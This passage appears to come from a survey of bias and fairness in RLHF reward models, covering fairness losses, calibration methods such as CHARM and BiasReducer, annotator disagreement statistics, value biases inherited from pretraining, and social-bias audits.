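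In the additive loss, F is n times the index, so its weight grows with the number of pairs it covers. If the calculation uses a full batch of 256 pairs, raising the index from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the loss by 2.56. A model that guesses has a Bradley-Terry loss of only 0.69, so the fairness term could dominate training. The index is J = m²/(m² + s²), where m is the mean margin and s is the standard deviation of the margins, so a model can raise it by increasing its average margin relative to the spread. If the average is positive, this also tends to put more pairs in the right order, which might limit the damage.

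### Why equal margins leave the levels free

Both losses depend on the rewards only through the margins, so neither can correct a prompt offset directly. The ordinary model's mean margins were 0.87 on helpful data and 1.08 on harmless data, which gives a Jain's index of 0.99. By this measure, the model was already almost perfectly fair between the categories, even though their reward levels were 2.9 points apart.

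The levels still moved in Ouyang and colleagues' plots. The ordinary model's rewards for helpful and harmless data form two clearly separate humps, while the humps overlap much more for both fair models. The same happened with chat and safety prompts from RewardBench, which the models had not trained on. The additive version also shifted the whole range of rewards, from roughly −12 to 2 up to roughly −2 to 10. Its loss is the same with or without that shift, which suggests the levels are a by-product of how the network happened to train.

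A different loss changes how the network trains, and the gap between categories may shrink as a side effect. It might also shrink with a different random seed. Ouyang and colleagues don't compare several runs of the ordinary model, so the cause of the reduction is unclear. Its size is also unclear, because they report average rewards only for the ordinary model.

A loss applied directly to the rewards could control their levels. *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* proposes minimising the mutual information between reward and harm category, which is how much knowing a response's reward reduces uncertainty about its category. Mutual information is zero only if every category has the same distribution of rewards. The paper reports better fairness across the 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and a smaller disparity on HH-RLHF after reinforcement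 learning. This method targets offsets, but it would also remove differences between categories that reflect the quality of the responses.

### What the fair models were better at

Accuracy hardly changed:

| Reward model | RewardBench average | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench, safety | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.11% | 57.02% | 77.43% | 74.38% | 73.23% |
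| Additive | 78.38% | 57.02% | 78.24% | 73.49% | 73.62% |
| Multiplicative | 77.50% | 53.29% | 76.76% | 74.30% | 73.62% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that improving fairness did not reduce performance, which is reasonable except for the drop on hard chat prompts. But category offsets don't affect accuracy in comparing responses to the same prompt, so the table can't show whether equal reward levels across categories are useful.

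They also argue that fair rewards help with selecting data. They sampled up to 64 responses per prompt from a language model and had each reward model pick the best one. The fair models' picks won more often on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers. Equal reward levels across categories can't explain this gain, because the reward models were choosing among responses to the same prompt. The fair models must have ranked some of those responses differently. They may have had less length bias, since their scores for very short and very long responses also became more similar. That could help on AlpacaEval 2, because its main measure adjusts for length.

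For the policy experiments, Ouyang and colleagues added their fairness terms to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

| Base model | DPO | R-DPO | DPO, additive | DPO, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16.7% | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 19.7% |

The fairness terms clearly improve on plain DPO, but a simple length penalty achieves most of the gain. The researchers also tested different values of α on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the same benchmarks they use to report their results, so the chosen value may look better than it is.

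These gains can't come from correcting offsets. DPO's implicit reward is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started as. The policy's probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's implicit rewards would break this constraint. Ouyang and colleagues predicted that unfair rewards would make a chatbot more helpful but less harmless, but neither benchmark measures harmlessness.

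They also tried five fairness functions from the family that includes Jain's index, and all gave length-controlled win rates between 19.7% and 20.5% on Llama 3. One function takes the square root of each margin's share of the total, which is undefined when the share is negative, and the paper gives no rule for that case. Since such different functions worked about equally well, the benefit may come from restraining extreme margins in general.

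The last test used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The ordinary model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher, which is a response tilt rather than an offset. The score distributions for the two kinds of sentence were closer together for both fair models. The evidence is again a set of plots on scales of different widths, so the smaller gap in points could partly reflect a difference in units. Counting how often the more stereotypical sentence scores higher would avoid this problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) takes a pairwise approach of this kind, converting several bias datasets into preference pairs, including 2,123 from StereoSet. The plots also pool all nine types of bias, whereas the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting differences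 for each category as well as overall.

### Calibrating against human votes

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses outside evidence about how often one kind of response should win. It found that reward models overrate responses from certain language models, especially those that had been through preference optimisation. The category here is the model that wrote the response. Because two models can answer the same prompt, this bias is a response tilt, which comparisons can correct.

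The method has four steps:

1. An overrated language model and a reference model both answer 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The two models' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, give the overrated model's expected win rate: 1/(1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)). Here O is the overrated model and R the reference.
3. The researchers find a constant Δ that, when added to all of the overrated model's scores, makes its average predicted win rate match the expected one.
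4. In each pair, the response with the higher adjusted score becomes the preferred one, and the reward model trains on these new labels.

For example, a model rated 100 points below the reference should win 36% of the time. If this requires Δ = −1.6, a response that led by 1 point now loses, and one that led by 2 points still wins.

To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues define a mismatch degree. If P is the expected win rate and P̂ the reward model's, it is

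|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

If the reward model gives the model in the example an 80% win rate, the mismatch is 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69.

They calibrated five reward models, using Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as the small overrated model and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. They tested the results on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The reward model with the largest mismatch (0.639) improved from 69.9% to 71.5% overall and from 68.7% to 73.9% on chat. Training it on the same pairs without the correction gave 70.0%. The reward model with the smallest mismatch (0.162) got slightly worse.

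Applying one constant to all of a model's responses is an imprecise correction. Before calibration, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61, so the bias towards emojis had become a bias against them.

The category-wise version fits a separate constant for each type of prompt. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the prompts into six types and found that the mismatch varied widely: 0.322 for mathematics, 0.411 for instruction following, 0.538 for creative writing, 0.736 for code, 0.875 for other prompts and 0.894 for factual questions. On factual questions, the reward model must have predicted at least an 89% chance, on average, that Gemma would win. This spread is good evidence that the size of a bias can depend heavily on content.

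The exact figures are less certain because the calculation seems to use the same overall Elo ratings for every type of prompt. If people choose Gemma less often on mathematics prompts than on other prompts, the real mismatch in mathematics is larger than 0.322.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 69.9% |
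| One constant | 72.5% | 62.9% | 54.4% | 95.7% | 71.4% |
| One constant per category | 74.2% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 96.2% | 72.3% |

Separate constants added 0.9 points on average, but larger mismatches did not consistently bring larger gains. Mathematics had the smallest mismatch and gained 1.3 points, while code had a large one and gained 0.1. Part of the difference may also be noise, since a single constant had already reached 73.9% on chat in the main experiment.

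To test the effect on a chatbot, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on pairs labelled by either the original or the calibrated reward model. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the chatbot followed 72.1% of instructions before training, 72.3% after training with the original labels and 74.5% with the calibrated ones. Under the strictest scoring, the figures were 56.8%, 56.2% and 57.7%. This test used a single constant, so we don't yet know whether the category-wise version produces a better chatbot.

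### Fairness as a constraint on training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, require the reward model to treat demographic groups alike. For each pair, the model predicts a probability that people prefer the response they actually chose. The constraints limit how far the average of this probability may differ between groups:

- Demographic parity compares the averages over all pairs.
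- Equalised odds compares them separately for pairs that the model orders correctly and pairs that it gets wrong.
- Counterfactual fairness compares them among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Training minimises the usual loss plus λ · C, where C is the amount by which the difference between groups exceeds the permitted limit. A second step raises λ, and so the penalty, for as long as the limit is exceeded. Comparing every pair of groups would take a lot of computation when there are many groups, so the method compares each group with one reference group. If every group is within 0.05 of the reference, any two groups are within 0.10 of each other.

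Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, which records its participants' backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ. Its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so choosing a person over "unknown" can reveal a stereotype. The table shows the bias score on these questions, where lower is better:

| Base model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
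|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the same questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points. In a second test, the reward models picked the least toxic of ten responses to prompts about many identities. Toxicity relative to unselected responses fell from 0.71 to as low as 0.19 for Gemma, but only from 1.01 to 0.93 for Phi-3 and from 0.95 to 0.91 for Qwen.

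The "original" column is the language model before any reward training. A reward model trained on PRISM without constraints would have been a better baseline, because PRISM's varied participants might account for some of the improvement.

Developers could apply the same constraints to content categories, but all three use probabilities that depend only on margins, so offsets would cancel again. Demographic parity would also be a mistake if people disagree more about some categories than others, because a well-calibrated model should be less confident in those categories.

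*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests how changing a prompt affects the reward, which the counterfactual constraint doesn't do despite its name. The paper samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores each response twice, once with the original prompt and once with a copy that differs only in race or gender. Because the response stays the same, any difference in reward comes from the prompt.

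This design can separate an offset from a tilt. Let D_A be the reward under prompt A minus the reward under prompt B for responses written for A, and let D_B be the same difference for responses written for B. Then

offset = (D_A + D_B)/2 and own-prompt bonus = (D_A − D_B)/2.

If D_A is 0.20 and D_B is −0.10, prompt A has an offset of 0.05, and each response gets a bonus of 0.15 under the prompt it was written for. The measured bonuses were about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. An algorithm that subtracts each prompt's mean reward removes the offset but not the bonus, so the policy learns to tailor its responses to the user's race or gender.

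This is the cleanest measurement of an offset in any of these studies, but it works only when one response suits both prompts, and no response suits both a question about rice and a question about painkillers. Even when the comparison is between groups of people, using identical questions can be unrealistic. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* points out that different groups may prefer to ask different questions.

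### Editing a finished reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final layer of the reward model. This layer computes the reward as w · h + b, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

They start from a fixed list of response attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An encoder learns to detect each attribute from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that change only that attribute, for instance by making a response longer. The researchers then find the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and remove some of the reward's dependence on it:

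w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C.

If w = (2, 1) and C = (1, 0), then λ = 1 gives w′ = (0, 1), and the reward no longer depends on the direction C. With λ = 0.5, w′ = (1, 1), which halves the dependence. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes the rewards most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits. This requires responses and their scores but no preference labels. With 100 examples, the method made the same choice as with the full dataset 89% of the time.

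| Average accuracy of five reward models | Original | Best retraining baseline | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points are impressive for a method that doesn't retrain the network. But even after the 18.0-point gain, on a test where style conflicts with people's preferences, the average reward model is only about as accurate as guessing. Choosing the edits for each dataset mattered most on the last two tests. On the hard RM-Bench pairs, one fixed edit did slightly better than the best single edit chosen for the dataset (6.6 points against 6.2).

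Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots with one of the edited reward models. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. An AI judge rated their quality 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was the same with both reward models, but the edited one produced shorter and less sycophantic answers.

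Adding "is about medication" to the list of attributes would require changing the method, because the encoder learns from differences between two responses to the same prompt, and either both responses are about medication or neither is. The existing edits might still move offsets by accident, because changing w changes the reward of every response whose representation lies partly along C. The within-pair accuracy that Liu and colleagues report wouldn't reveal such a change.

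### One correction can cause another bias

Reducing a reward model's bias overall can create a new bias in a particular category. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect a reward model's performance on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should make the model rely less on length and formatting, and retrained it with them. Accuracy on hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%.

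However, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, when the correct answer was also the more elaborate one. A proper answer to such a prompt is usually longer than a refusal, so a model that has learned to penalise length may favour refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

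They then set separate targets for each type of content. Accuracy on hard pairs improved less, by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, but average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points instead of falling by 0.4. The score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 before. Like CHARM's category-wise version, this suggests that developers should check a correction in each category even when the bias it targets is unrelated to content.

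### Direct correction or diverse preferences?

A bias can be corrected directly only after someone has identified it. Learning diverse preferences uses people's disagreements and doesn't require a list of biases, but it does require more information about the people.

| Approach | What it targets | What it needs | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unequal margins | Preference pairs | Reward distributions, accuracy, chatbot quality |
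| Zhu and colleagues | Tilt towards certain models' responses | Elo ratings; category labels for the finer version | Mismatch with human votes, accuracy, instruction following |
| Choi and colleagues | Unequal confidence between groups | Demographic labels | Stereotyping, toxicity |
| Liu and colleagues | Tilt towards listed attributes | A list of attributes and rewritten responses | Accuracy when style misleads, verbosity, sycophancy |
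| Learning diverse preferences | Disagreement that one reward model hides | Several judgements per pair, or records of who made each choice | Mostly accuracy, calibration and detection of disagreement |

The two approaches can also conflict. If people split 95 to 5 on one pair and 55 to 45 on another, the ideal margins are 2.94 and 0.20, and their Jain's index is only 0.57. The additive loss would penalize a reward model that represents this disagreement correctly as unfair, and would push the two margins together. Padmakumar and colleagues' method widens margins where people agree, so combining it with the additive loss would make little sense.

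None of the studies discussed here compares direct correction with learning diverse preferences on the same measure of category bias. Studies of both approaches use PRISM, but LoRe's tests on it measured accuracy, while Choi and colleagues measured stereotyping.

HH-RLHF is the easiest dataset to use for a comparison. Like Ouyang and colleagues, both Zeng and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on its two halves. The average reward for each half would show whether Zeng's and Siththaranjan's methods narrow the 2.9-point gap.

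## What can diverse preference data not fix?

Even when annotators represent a population perfectly, a few judgements per pair give only a rough estimate of how that population is divided. More annotators would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't show why people disagree or correct a bias that came from somewhere other than annotators' choices.

### How many annotators does a pair need?

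Suppose a share p of a population prefers response A to response B, and m people drawn at random each judge the pair. As Li and colleagues prove, the share of them who choose A equals p on average. It varies from sample to sample, though, with a variance of

p(1 − p)/m.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. If the population is evenly split, four annotators give a standard error of √(0.25/4) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 0.25/0.05² = 100 annotators.

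MultiPref has four judgements per pair. When opinion is evenly divided, four randomly chosen annotators split two to two only 37.5% of the time. Half the time they split three to one, which would imply a margin of 1.10 even though the correct margin is zero. The remaining 12.5% of the time they all agree.

Averages over many pairs are much more reliable than estimates for a single pair. If a share p of people prefer one response in a pair, two people chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), so thousands of pairs with two judgements each can show how often people disagree in a category overall. Two judgements per pair aren't enough to show which pairs divide people. A reward model can generalise from similar pairs, but this helps little when a pair is unlike any other.

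Comparing groups takes far more data, and comparing groups across categories takes more again:

| Quantity to estimate | Judgements needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Share of everyone who prefers A | 100 |
| Difference between two groups | 400 |
| How much that difference varies between two categories | 1,600 |

The second row divides the judgements equally between two groups, and the third divides them equally between two groups in each of two categories. Each share then comes from fewer judgements, and the variances of all the shares add up. Two groups in each of six categories would need 4,800 judgements for the same precision.

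These figures assume even splits and independent judgements. Many judgements from one person aren't independent, which is a problem when a few workers supply most of the data, as they did early on for HH-RLHF. A larger sample also doesn't help if it keeps leaving out the same people.

### Why an even split is hard to interpret

An even split can come from two opposed groups, general indifference, mistakes, or an ambiguous prompt that people who want the same thing read differently. If each person gives only one anonymous judgement, the ideal margin is zero in all four cases.

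*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that clearly shows opposed groups. Nationally, 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion, a split that would look the same if nobody cared either way. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

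Three kinds of extra data help to separate the causes:

| Cause of the split | The same person judges the pair again | The same people judge similar pairs | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed groups | Same answer | The same people side together | Different values or tastes |
| Indifference | A different answer half the time | No pattern | Little to choose between the responses |
| Ambiguous prompt | Same answer if the person's reading is stable | A pattern only if people misread in similar ways | Different readings of the request |
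| Error | Often a different answer | A few unreliable annotators may stand out | Reasons that don't fit the responses |

Repeated judgements are the most direct test of whether people hold firm views. Let p_i be the probability that annotator i chooses A on any one occasion. At an even split, two different people agree half the time. One person who judges the pair twice gives the same answer with an average probability of

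1/2 + 2 · Var(p_i),

where Var(p_i) is the variance of p_i between people. With two firm groups, every p_i is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, and people always repeat their answer. If everyone is indifferent, the variance is zero and they repeat it half the time. A result of 75% is still ambiguous, because half the annotators might have firm views while the rest choose at random, or everyone might lean about 85 to 15 in one direction or the other. People may also remember their first answer, which would make them look more certain than they are.

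Asking annotators for their reasons can help to rule out carelessness as the cause of disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators label each online post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlight the words behind their choice. Annotators disagreed on about half of the test posts, and on 42.6% of those, every label was either "hate speech" or "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Their average overlap was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for annotators who chose the same label. Careless readers who chose different labels should have highlighted different words, so these annotators seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate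 speech. Muhumuza and colleagues accept, however, that any single two-to-one split could still be a mistake.

They also tried to preserve disagreement between annotators when training hate speech classifiers. With majority labels, accuracy was 80.1% on undisputed posts and 57.9% on disputed ones. Soft labels made no significant difference, and a separate output for each annotator lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5%. However, the separate outputs made the classifier less confident when it confused hate speech and offensive posts (0.50 on average, compared with 0.71). Part of the gap in accuracy between undisputed and disputed posts comes from the test, which counts the majority label of three annotators as correct, even though three other annotators might have chosen a different label.

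### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many judgements don't reflect a preference. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges with a chatbot. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale up to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

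The researchers then looked at 44 inconsistent cases with identical text. They classed 57% as "non-attitudes", or answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The percentages rest on the researchers' own reading of a small number of cases, all selected for being inconsistent.

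People's ratings can also change with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

These inconsistencies don't appear to be purely random, so adding annotators may not average them out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering out unreliable annotators may also filter out a more permissive standard. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority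 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The type of inconsistency depended on the content. Inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges were all non-attitudes, while those of value-laden exchanges were mostly constructed preferences. A small margin in one category may therefore mean that individuals give unstable answers, even if no two groups disagree. Consistency checks also miss people who reliably apply different definitions. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass.

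### What a forced choice leaves out

A comparison doesn't record whether either response is acceptable. Annotators can split evenly between two bad answers or between two good ones. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject AI-written responses to 107 prompts on locally contested topics, judging each response separately. Each prompt had three responses and three participants. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority acceptance, so keeping only the most popular one would discard others that most participants accepted. The third response in each set had majority support on 73 prompts but was the most popular on only 14.

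The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-accepted responses mostly reflects how readily people accept an answer. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, the figure would still have been about 80%. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence that the discarded responses express coherent local views. A reward model can also give two acceptable answers the same score, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, acceptability judgements, like ratings, supply the absolute level that comparisons lack.

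### How the method of collection changes the result

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) tested how much the outcome depends on who rates the responses and how researchers use the ratings. In the study, 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on these ratings, mostly with DPO and without a separate reward model. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness.

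The groups used different standards. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These differences carried over to the fine-tuned models. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These results don't show that one group gives better feedback, because a single AI judge scored emotional awareness and the groups disagree about what counts as emotionally aware.

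The choice of rating scale and the treatment of disagreement had larger effects on toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

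Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, but the amount of data may explain part of the result. About three raters scored each response on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in 85% of cases, so requiring unanimity would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides who disagreed with whom. This is also a problem for the researchers' conclusion. Perhaps the benefit came more from recording how toxic people found a response, which a majority vote can lose, than from preserving minority views. The results also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses group-relative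 advantages, reduced it by only 0.020.

### Less biased according to whom?

If groups disagree about the quality of a whole category, they also disagree about how much rewards should differ between categories, and so about what counts as category bias.

Suppose two groups rate responses from 0 to 4. Both give cooking answers an average of 3. Group A also gives direct answers about medication a 3, but Group B gives them a 1 because it thinks chatbots shouldn't answer such questions directly. A reward model on the same scale gives cooking answers 3 and medication answers 2, a gap of 1 point. The table shows the gap each standard would justify and the bias that remains.

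| Standard | Justified gap | Bias against medication |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's ratings | 0 | 1 |
| Group B's ratings | 2 | −1 |
| Average, equal groups | 1 | 0 |
| Average, 80% Group A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest rating from either group | 2 | −1 |

The same scores are biased against medication, biased in its favour or unbiased, depending on the row. No single pair of scores could be fair by both groups' standards. Surveying a million people would measure each group's average precisely, but it wouldn't bring the averages closer together.

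Response tilts have the same problem. If one group wants a direct answer and the other wants a referral to a doctor, any nonzero reward margin between the two responses favours one group. A margin of zero leaves the policy with whatever tendency it had before training, so it isn't neutral either.

A claim that one reward model is less biased than another therefore needs to specify a population and a rule for combining its members' judgements. Li and colleagues define the target as the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers a given response. If a developer replaces American users with users worldwide, that target can change even if nobody's preferences do. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group rather than match the average needs a different target.

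### Values inherited from pretraining

Some biases reach a reward model before it sees any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues show that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built from. They studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

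They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship". When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was moderate (a Cohen's d of about 0.4) but visible in the top answers. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. Even when one developer trained both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

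The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To find out how much preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank early, stopped changing about a third of the way through training and never disappeared. On a second dataset, they tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. For comparison, the two halves of HH-RLHF together have about 86,000 training pairs.

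Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 preference pairs. A large gap also remained between another team's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

These experiments varied the amount and source of the data but not the diversity of the annotators, so 50,000 pairs from more diverse annotators might do better or worse. Two reward models can also come to agree and still be wrong, since both may learn the biases of their shared training data. "Love" and "freedom" answer the same prompt, so the inherited difference between them is a response tilt, which suitable comparisons could correct. An inherited prompt offset should be harder to remove, and averaging several reward models built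 on the same language model wouldn't help if they all share it.

### What audits of social bias found

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* measured an offset of this kind between demographic groups. The same response scored 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and the average difference was the same for a man instead of a woman. The white version scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%. The average difference is small. Between two responses to the same prompt, it would be equivalent to a 56% preference for the higher-scoring one. Because the difference is an offset, the reward model can't have learned it directly from annotators' choices.

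The researchers then used this reward model to train a chatbot that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that didn't mention people. The chatbot became more helpful, but its answers to the two versions of a prompt grew less alike in tone and substance. The own-prompt bonus, rather than the offset, probably caused this. Penalising differences in reward between the two sets of answers, with both scored under the same prompt, slowed the divergence but didn't stop it.

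*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. It used seven open reward models to score every answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best (rank correlation 0.67). They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

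Part of this agreement may come from the method. A reward model whose scores barely differ between answers produces a nearly flat distribution, which will look closest to whichever group has the most varied opinions. This could help explain why groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Telling the reward model which group to represent had very small effects and mostly made the match worse. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may respond better to such instructions.

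A high benchmark score is no guarantee of low social bias either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. The table shows how closely those scores tracked other measures:

| Measure | Rank correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
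| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Size of gender bias on a separate test | −0.09 |

The negative correlation for gender stereotypes could be due to chance. The positive correlations for race and religion came mainly from differences between base-model families, and they disappeared when the researchers compared models within a family. The choice of base model seems to matter a great deal, as in Christian and colleagues' experiments.

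Overall averages can hide biases that point in opposite directions. One leading reward model scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 51% of all pairs, which looks almost neutral. But the figure was 64% for pairs about gender and 58% for pairs about professions, while the anti-stereotype scored higher in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of pairs about religion.

Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. A second reward model had almost no preference between male and female versions of otherwise identical sentences, yet it preferred the stereotype in 67% of gender pairs. Both results can be true because a model that favours men as engineers and women as nurses may show no preference for either gender on average.

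A third reward model chose stereotypes least often, in 41% of pairs, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a fitting, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, it chose the irrelevant sentence only 13% of the time, but it chose stereotypes in 55% of pairs.
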